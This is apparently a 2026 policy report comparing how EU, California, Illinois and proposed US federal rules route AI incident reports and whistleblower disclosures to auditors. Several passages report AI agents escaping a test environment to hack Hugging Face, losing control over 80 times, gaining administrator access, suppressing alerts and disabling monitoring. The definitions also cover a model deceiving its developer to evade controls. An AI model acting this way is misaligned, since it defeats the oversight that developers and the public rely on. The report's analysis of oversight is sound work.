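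According to a Commission official in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the Commission won't apply the rules to the test phase, but they take effect if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Article 55 gives this view some support, because it requires developers to reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. However, the exemption contains no exception for tests that go wrong, though it does exclude testing in real-world conditions. A court may have to decide whether a test that accidentally reaches the real world counts as testing in those conditions.

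Even if the Commission wins, many incidents would still go unreported. An escape that hit only an Australian company might not affect the EU market, and one that the developer contained in time would not. Either could reveal the same weakness as an attack on a European hospital.

### What had happened by December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so 24 August seems more likely. One set of requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries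 of their training data.

It is less clear when the office first asked about the summer's incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report from mid-October that the office had sent requests because the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. But the topics Virkkunen listed were the same as those of the August requests. According to ECO, she told journalists in Lisbon in November that on the previous Friday the office had sent specific questions about the incidents, asking how many there had been and which had taken place in Europe.

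Virkkunen also said that both companies had sent incident reports before then, but that the reports gave the Commission no overall picture. She said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. A strict reporting deadline can't solve that last problem, because it starts to run only once the developer finds out.

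The scientific panel met on 9 October, and Virkkunen spoke to it about the incidents. Punto Informatico attributes the information requests to the panel's advice, but does not mention a qualified alert.

The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Such requests are the mildest of the Commission's powers, and it had not publicly announced an evaluation, a demand for changes or a fine.

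### The four questions

*Must the auditor respond to a report?* In most cases the AI Office doesn't have to respond. It must reply to whistleblowers because it has promised to, and it must give some downstream providers a hearing, but no sender can force it to investigate. A sender it ignores could complain to the European Ombudsman, who can criticise the Commission but can't overrule it.

*Does the auditor check that reporting channels work?* It has begun to check one of them, incident reporting, by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred. This gave it a way to find out whether they had reported them all, though the answers still come from the companies. There is no public sign that it has asked engineers whether they feel safe reporting, or sent a test report through a developer's internal channel.

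Employees, downstream providers and the panel can report to the AI Office without the developer's permission, but incident reports depend on the developer because it writes them. The employees' channel is the most valuable, but its legal protection doesn't cover staff in the United States.

Each mechanism would still partly work if the other failed. The AI Office can act without a tip, as its requests about training data show. The reports are more vulnerable, because only the Commission can enforce the model rules. If the AI Office were slow or afraid of a developer, no other regulator could take over. However, the Directive allows the staff it protects to go to the press if the authority takes no appropriate action within the time allowed for feedback, or if the public is in imminent danger.

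Sending all reports to a single office does not ensure that they are integrated with evaluations. The staff who read a report can order an evaluation without waiting for another agency to pass the report on, but they can also choose not to act on it. Vincent Ostrom's objection to a hierarchy with field offices also applies, since all the reports go to one institution that may have reasons to ignore them. Bloomberg notes that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The office is more vulnerable to political pressure if it can ignore reports without explaining why.

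The AI Office still needs some discretion, because rivals could waste its time if it had to evaluate a model after every complaint. It would be enough to require the office, within a fixed period, to assess each qualified alert and each credible whistleblower report, and to give the Board written reasons if it took no action. The Board could then notice if the office kept setting aside reports about the same developer, without the developer learning that anyone had reported it.

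The follow-up to the summer's incidents shows that the AI Office can respond to reports without such a duty. But these were among the year's most widely publicised AI failures, and the companies had disclosed them before the office asked about them. An anonymous message about a shortened test in Dublin would not have that publicity, and the office could set it aside without anyone outside the Commission knowing.

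## California: incident reports, protected employees and registered auditors

California has required frontier developers to report dangerous incidents since January 2026. Eight months later, it passed its first two laws on AI auditors, neither of which requires developers to have an audit.

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year. He then convened the experts, Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explains, they recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as near-term priorities, and SB 53 was an attempt to make those recommendations law. The report also argued for assessments by outsiders, under the motto "trust but verify". A draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from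 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

Brookings describes California's approach as starting with structured transparency and using the evidence to design later regulation. This approach can only work if developers have to report what the state needs to know.

### What developers must send to the state

The California Legislature's *SB 53* covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the European threshold. It places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

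A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk, protects its model weights and uses outside assessors. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved, though it can comply by stating that none were.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of the listed things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

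All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also write and send the office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

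| Who reports | What they report | Who receives it | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Review it |
| Large frontier developer | Summary of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing specific |
| Member of the public | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing, though it may review the report |
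| Covered employee | Serious danger or a breach of SB 53 | Attorney General's whistleblower hotline | Refer the call to the appropriate authority |
| Covered employee of a large developer | The same, anonymously | The developer | Update the employee monthly, and its officers and directors quarterly |

The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to investigate after its review. From 2027, it must publish a yearly summary of the incidents without naming anyone, and the Attorney General must do the same for employees' reports.

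A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report an incident, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, or does not follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can seek these penalties. For a company with revenue just over the threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, compared with up to 3 per cent in the EU.

Because the frameworks are public, outsiders can compare them with what a company does, but only where its conduct is also public. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and therefore SB 53, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

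### Which employees and which incidents

Critics of SB 53 argue that it protects too few employees and defines incidents too narrowly. A "covered employee" is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of SB 53. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

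Suppose an engineer who maintains a developer's servers notices that a research team has switched off monitoring on an unreleased model. Safety isn't her job, so SB 53 probably doesn't protect her, but California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government. If the company committed in its framework to monitoring the model, switching the monitoring off may be a breach, and she would be protected. If it made no such commitment, the same act may be dangerous but legal, and only a colleague on the safety team would be protected for reporting it.

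The gap is therefore smaller than it first appears, but it is widest at companies that commit to the least in their frameworks. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that conduct can be seriously dangerous without breaking any law, and suggested that protections might need to cover such conduct too. The engineer would also have to work all this out before speaking, probably with a lawyer. Contractors are worse off because SB 53 covers only employees. An earlier draft would have protected some contractors.

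SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

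The fourth excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. It is also the only one that can cover a near miss, and the developer initially decides whether the risk has risen enough. If a foreign spy copied a model's weights and no one had yet been harmed, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft to California. A signatory to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice would have five days to report it.

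A narrow definition keeps trivial reports away from an office that mostly deals with fires and earthquakes, but the state will find it hard to learn from the reports which smaller failures come before large ones. The California Legislature told the Department of Technology to recommend annual updates, starting in 2027, to the definitions of frontier models and developers, but not to those of incidents and employees.

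### Registered auditors and voluntary verification

Newsom signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The law's registration and independence rules apply from 2029.

AB 1405 regulates auditors but does not require developers to use them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes an early version that set minimum standards for audits under any state statute. By March 2026, according to an automated summary in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, the bill banned conflicts of interest and made the state's Government Operations Agency responsible for handling reports of misconduct by auditors. These reports are a useful addition because junior staff at an audit firm may know that the firm softened a finding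 to keep a client.

The same version banned auditors from disclosing information without authorisation. Developers need a rule like this before they will share their secrets with anyone. But if an auditor finds an incident that the developer should have reported, the exceptions to the ban will determine whether the auditor may tell the state.

Under SB 813, the state designates private bodies as independent verification organisations (IVOs) with expertise in assessing AI risks. The law is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. IVOs must use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the timetable. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to carry out its duties on selecting and regulating IVOs, and must convene working groups to identify standards.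 Each IVO must then report annually to the agency and the Legislature, starting at least a year after its designation. If the agency designated the first IVO at the deadline, the first report would come in 2029.

Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 aims to speed up both laws. It also directs the state to consider placing IVOs inside developers, where they could see far more than an auditor who receives selected documents. As of December 2026, the state is still only considering this.

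### Why a developer might volunteer

Under SB 813 as McNerney introduced it, a court hearing a lawsuit over an injury or property damage would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The official digest of the enacted law contains no such presumption.

The presumption would have given developers a strong reason to have their models certified, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. It would have made it harder for victims to win compensation when that certifier had missed something. Dropping it protects victims but leaves developers with little reason to join the voluntary system.

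A developer can still benefit from an audit. It can tell a court that it sought independent advice, although the court no longer has to presume anything from this. A favourable report may reassure a bank or hospital that wants to use the model. The developer can also describe the audit in the section of its SB 53 report on outside evaluators, and use it to prepare for compulsory audits in other states, such as Illinois.

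An audit also creates evidence, so if an auditor warns that a test environment is insecure and the developer carries on, a jury may later see the warning. A careful company could fix the problem and use the audit to show its diligence, but one that expects bad findings has a good reason not to request an audit. A voluntary scheme is therefore likely to attract the developers that need it least.

### The suit against OpenAI

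On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the safety of its testing. It was the first state lawsuit over cyberattacks by AI agents, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The lawsuit's main example is the July attack on Hugging Face.

The suit relies on two older areas of law. Under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested its models. He also alleges a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

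The complaint also covers incidents other than the Hugging Face hack. It alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also cites OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

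The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the suit, doesn't mention SB 53. Two months earlier, Bonta's office had named SB 53 among the laws it was using to hold developers accountable. SB 53's narrow definition of an incident may explain the change. The public accounts of these events describe no deaths or injuries, so under SB 53 the state would probably have had to show that a model deceived OpenAI and materially increased catastrophic risk, neither of which the older laws require.

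Bonta's announcement calls the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A loss of control is not necessarily an attack on another organisation, and no one has separately confirmed 80 attacks.

The state therefore got the figure from the company under investigation, and the state's announcement attributes it to neither an SB 53 report nor a whistleblower. The Attorney General opened a formal inquiry in September, after the attack became public, and served a subpoena on 30 September. His office says OpenAI still hasn't answered its detailed questions. The complaint says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications, according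 to a passage first reported by CyberScoop and relayed in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Because SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI sent any of the 80 to the Office of Emergency Services.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published a technical report and a separate independent report, notified the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the Attorney General. Other developers have had similar incidents, and Reuters notes that OpenAI and other AI firms often disclosed them weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

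In its complaint, the state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted every misled customer. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. More importantly for oversight, it wants a court order requiring OpenAI to make its testing safe.

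Such a case could end in a compulsory audit even though no California statute requires one. In August 2026, Bonta and other attorneys general announced a $17 billion settlement with Meta over social media's harm to young users. The settlement includes an independent auditor to oversee compliance. A similar settlement with OpenAI would put an auditor inside a frontier developer's testing programme, but only after the harm had happened and a long legal fight had ended.

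In September, Bonta and a coalition of attorneys general also urged Congress to create mandatory federal oversight of safety testing. They wanted investigators with a broad mandate and direct access to company records to look into incidents and publish their findings, much as the NTSB does in aviation.

### The four questions

No California rule requires anyone to send incident reports or employees' disclosures to an auditor. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General may pass reports to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but not to independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private. The Government Operations Agency could receive a report and then tell an IVO what to look for, but the digest of SB 813 mentions no duty to do so.

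Auditors also don't have to check that the reporting channels work. A large developer's directors receive quarterly updates on its internal channel, but they are in charge of the company the complaints are about. The Attorney General's yearly summary can't show whether fear kept employees from reporting.

Reports can reach the state without the developer's permission. A member of the public can write to the Office of Emergency Services, and a covered employee can call the Attorney General, whose office has also invited anyone with relevant information about OpenAI to contact it. Telling an auditor is riskier, because SB 53 doesn't protect covered employees who disclose a danger to outside auditors, and the general whistleblower law doesn't protect disclosures to private ones either. If the state placed an IVO inside a developer, a safety engineer might sit next to its staff every day and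 still risk her job by telling them about a failed test. Adding designated IVOs to the protected recipients would be a small amendment, and it should come before any plan to put them inside companies.

Reporting works without audits in California, which has no system of frontier audits yet. Reports can also go to more than one office. The Governor controls the Office of Emergency Services and the Government Operations Agency, but voters elect the Attorney General separately, so he can act when the Governor would rather not. The state has a financial incentive to go easy on developers, but Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this money helped turn a state budget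 deficit into a surplus.

The planned audits are less secure. An IVO could keep working if reports stopped, but only for as long as developers wanted to hire it.

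## Illinois and the federal bills: compulsory audits by private firms

Illinois is the first American state to require audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and the yearly audits start in 2028. Congress is considering two related bills. One would make the largest developers hire government-licensed assessors, and the other would protect people who report dangers at AI companies.

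### What the Illinois auditor must examine

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that SB 315 closely follows the definitions and thresholds of California's SB 53. The Illinois law therefore covers the same companies, and its main addition is the compulsory audit.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the formal name of SB 315, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance with Section 10. That section requires the developer to

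- publish a safety framework and follow it;
- publish a report with each new model;
- send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use; and
- make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough power.

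An auditor could therefore discover that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run, but doesn't have to judge whether the promised tests were adequate. The framework must cover ten topics, such as cybersecurity and internal use, but the developer sets its own risk thresholds, and lenient thresholds make the audit easier to pass.

Section 15 covers incident reports and Section 20 covers the employees' reporting channel, so neither is formally part of the audit. The auditor may still be able to see the incident reports, because it is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work. The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and an auditor checking whether the developer followed that procedure could reasonably ask for the reports the developer sent to the state.

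Section 17 strengthens the auditor's case. It lets a developer comply with an equivalent federal law instead if that law requires independent audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting". The drafters seem to have assumed that the Illinois audit also covers incident reporting. A developer that wanted to refuse could reply that Section 10, which defines the audit, doesn't mention incident reporting.

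The auditor has weaker grounds for testing the employees' reporting channel. It could treat the channel as one of the company's internal controls, but it doesn't have to find out whether staff trust the channel. The auditor's right of access covers materials but does not mention interviews. The developer may also restrict note-taking and copying, or require the auditor to read documents on site. An audit based on the company's documents, without interviews or model tests, would be near the lowest of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose.

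### Who sees the results

The auditor gives the developer the full report. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The text the legislature passed gives these offices access only "with redactions", even if they ask, although one summary in the National Law Review states that they receive the full report. The developer must explain each redaction, but the Act provides no way to challenge one. The Attorney General would probably need an investigation or a lawsuit to get the redacted material.

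| Document | Emergency agency and Attorney General | Auditor | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full audit report | No right to it | Writes it | No |
| Redacted audit report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer's incident report | Yes, within 72 hours | Only if necessary for the audit | Only anonymous totals |
| Employee's report to the state | Yes, whichever office the employee contacts | No | No |

The 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. As in California, the developer has 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and members of the public can report incidents too. Illinois also uses California's definition of an incident, so most near misses don't count.

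The employee protections also closely follow California's. They cover only staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, and they include an anonymous internal channel at large developers. Protected staff may report to both the emergency management agency and the Attorney General, who already runs a hotline for workplace complaints.

Suppose a safety engineer tells the Illinois Attorney General in February 2028 that her company cut short a test required by its framework. In March, an auditor reads the company's records, which describe the test as complete, and finds substantial compliance. The Attorney General then has the engineer's account and the redacted audit report, and can sue the company for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. No official in California could compare two such accounts, because California has no compulsory audits. But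 the Illinois Attorney General doesn't have to compare them or tell the auditor what the engineer said, so the auditor might repeat the mistake the following year.

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. By then, large developers must have filed a statement naming their owners and contacts. The framework and audit requirements start on 1 January 2028. The National Law Review also gives January 2028 as the start of incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but the Act sets that date only for the framework and the audit, so the reporting duties seem to start in January 2027.

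New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, but it does not require an audit. Latham & Watkins found nothing in New York or California law comparable to the Illinois audit. According to Mondaq, the RAISE Act also takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. It would require large developers to undergo a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO). A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI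 Security would license the IVOs and could revoke their licences.

An IVO would judge both whether the developer's precautions are adequate and whether the developer follows them. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no accepted way to measure either. Two honest IVOs could disagree about the same model because one expected greater medical benefits from it, and the developer would have a reason to hire the more optimistic one.

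The assessment would work as follows:

1. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO how it will respond to the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives its opinion on whether that response is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes the IVO's opinion.

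IVOs would have access to staff and computer systems as well as documents. The government could see the unredacted report on request. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. The first suspension order could last up to 45 days.

The bill also links incident reports to assessments more closely than Illinois does. Developers would report incidents to the Under Secretary, who could then order an extra assessment but would not have to. Nothing in the bill requires the government to pass incident reports to the IVO. An IVO would have to file a supplemental report within seven days of concluding, "in light of new information", that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid. A tip from an engineer could be such information, but an IVO that ignored it would not have to file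 anything, because the duty starts only when the IVO reaches that conclusion.

The definition of an incident is much broader than in the state laws. A developer would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model and any unauthorised access to its weights, even if no one was hurt. This would cover many of the near misses that California and Illinois leave out.

In exchange, the bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. Trahan's office says it would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress chose a weak auditing system, Illinois could not keep a stronger one. State attorneys general could still choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers for violations.

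LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* entry listed the bill as still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the bill might be part of a larger package ready for a vote in December. Any bill not passed by the time the current Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must start again. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on frontier models but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

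### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the other bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors, whatever their job, who report a security flaw that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would therefore do more than SB 53 to protect workers such as the engineer who maintains a developer's servers, and to cover conduct that is dangerous but legal.

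A person could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, Congress, or someone at the company with the authority to act. If the company retaliated, the person could complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to court if the department had not decided the case within 180 days. A person who won would be entitled to their job back, double the lost pay, and compensation for other losses. The company could not use a contract to take these rights away. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements deters people from speaking.

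These remedies address retaliation, but the bill would not create an office to receive reports or require anyone to investigate the danger itself. An engineer worried that a model could help make weapons would have to choose a recipient, and might pick an agency where no one could understand the report. Legal protection may also do little by itself. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the 2002 protections led more employees to expose corporate fraud, though their data covered only the first two years.

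Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, in late September 2026. The bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

### What the two bills would do together

Neither bill mentions the other, although Obernolte sponsors one and, according to Legal 500, co-sponsors the other. The FRONTIER Act would create examiners with deep access and the whistleblower bill would protect employees, but neither would do both.

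The two bills would still complement each other, because Grassley's bill protects people who report "any violation of Federal law" related to AI, and the FRONTIER Act would create several new violations. For example, it would be illegal for a developer to deny an IVO access to records, or for an IVO to knowingly leave something important out of its report. A developer's employee who reported the withheld records to the Under Secretary would be protected. A junior assessor who reported that her own firm had softened a finding to keep a client would very likely be protected too, because Grassley's bill covers employers in general, not only AI companies.

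Protection would be less certain for an engineer who spoke directly to the IVO. An IVO is a private firm, so it is probably not a "regulatory official" or "agency". The engineer could argue that the IVO's staff work for the developer and have the authority to investigate, so speaking to them is protected as an internal report. That argument gets weaker the more independent the IVO is. It would be simpler for either bill to name licensed IVOs as recipients of protected reports.

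If both bills were law, a contractor who discovered that a developer had kept a failed test out of the files it gives the IVO could safely tell the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary could then order an extra assessment and have the IVO question the staff who ran the test. This is probably the best route from a report to an audit in any of the American laws and bills, though it depends on the Under Secretary deciding to use it.

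### The case for private auditors

Supporters of private auditors argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that fixed rules soon become outdated. They say private firms can hire specialists and change their methods faster, and that competition should make them improve. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law and AI, sets out this reasoning fairly before criticising the approach.

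The FRONTIER Act accordingly leaves the methods to the IVOs. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises it for not writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, adds that the government could revoke an IVO's licence if its methods failed in practice. This could give IVOs a strong reason to be strict. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix.

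There is also the polycentric argument that several firms with different methods are less likely to all miss a problem than a single public office is. But the firms would have only a handful of very large developers to audit, perhaps too few to keep many of them in business. The FRONTIER Act would also make them all depend on one Under Secretary for their licences.

Evidence from other industries supports dividing audits between public bodies and private firms. Stein and colleagues compared auditing in nine fields and concluded that public bodies should take a direct part in the most safety-critical examinations of AI models, particularly those that need access to a model's inner workings. The information is sensitive, mistakes could cause serious harm, and developers' claims are expensive to verify. Under public oversight, private auditors could handle governance and security audits and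 tests that need only customer-level access. Governments would need to build up expertise for their role, possibly employing hundreds of people in a jurisdiction as large as the United States.

By that standard, the Illinois audit is a reasonable job for a private firm, because it mostly concerns whether a company kept its promises. The FRONTIER Act would give private firms the harder job of judging whether a model is safe enough. The government would keep the final decision through emergency orders, but the Secretary of Commerce would often rely on what the IVOs chose to report.

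### What happened when companies stopped choosing their auditors

The Institute for Law and AI objects that developers would usually choose and pay the organisations that certify them. SB 315 prohibits the most obvious conflicts of interest: developers and auditors may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. But a developer can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient.

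An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much this can matter. The state required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the environmental regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system with three main changes:

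- each plant got an auditor at random instead of choosing one
- a common fund paid the auditors a fixed fee
- independent technicians repeated some of the measurements

In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but the independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report that a plant met the standard when it didn't. The plants responded by polluting less, and the dirtiest ones made the largest reductions.

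Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants that had not hired them. Their incentives therefore seem to explain the difference better than a lack of skill. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much good random assignment would do without repeated measurements, or repeated measurements without random assignment.

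Neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act would assign auditors at random. So few firms are qualified that the draw might be between two or three, and some of those might have a conflict of interest. Random assignment would still prevent a developer from rewarding a lenient auditor with another contract. Illinois could easily set up a common fund for audits, since it will already charge large developers a share of the cost of running its own Act. It could add the auditors' fees to that charge and pay the auditors itself.

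Repeating the auditors' work is harder. Two teams may get different answers from a model because they prompted it differently, whereas a technician can measure a chimney's emissions again the following week. Rechecks would work best on matters of record, such as whether a test took place and who saw the result. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" an earlier one, so it would at least permit rechecks like those the Gujarat technicians did. Illinois has no equivalent provision, and its officials would struggle to recheck an audit with only a redacted report.

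The Institute for Law and AI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that misjudged a developer would lose its own money, which is a better incentive than an auditor's fee. But an insurer can't lose more than it has, and the worst AI accidents could cost far more than that. It would also have little reason to care about near misses that it expected would never lead to a claim. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, makes IVOs immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except where wilful misconduct causes death or serious physical injury. This may persuade cautious firms to enter the market, but it leaves the licence as the main check on careless ones.

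### The four questions

Illinois does not require the auditor to respond to reports. The state has to review developers' incident reports but doesn't have to send them to the auditor, who has no duty to ask for them. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to requiring a response, because an IVO would have to tell the government if new information overturned an earlier favourable finding. An amendment could require the IVO to record every credible report it receives and explain in its next assessment how it responded, without identifying the source.

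Illinois auditors don't have to check that reporting channels work, although a conscientious auditor could examine the internal channel as part of the company's controls. An IVO would have to assess a developer's governance and would have access to its staff, so it could ask them privately whether they felt safe reporting. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't require the developer to have an internal channel.

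People can report to the Illinois authorities without the developer's permission, but SB 315 doesn't protect an employee who goes to the auditor. At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act would let the public report incidents confidentially to the Under Secretary, but employees would also need Grassley's bill to protect them from retaliation.

In Illinois, audits and reporting would each keep working if the other failed. The audit takes place every year even if no one reports anything, and reports go to state offices that don't depend on the auditor. This is an advantage over California, which doesn't require developers to be audited. But the penalties are low. A very large company that refused an audit would risk a fine of at most $1 million the first time, which might harm it less than an honest auditor could. The FRONTIER Act's penalty of up to $1 million per day of violation would be much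 harder to treat as a business expense.

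## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: who noticed and who investigated

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. The Illinois audit law was five days old and its first audits were more than a year away. The European Commission could not enforce its rules on developers until August. Discovering the attack therefore depended on Hugging Face and OpenAI.

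The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in what OpenAI intended to be a closed environment. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

### The warnings inside OpenAI

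The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

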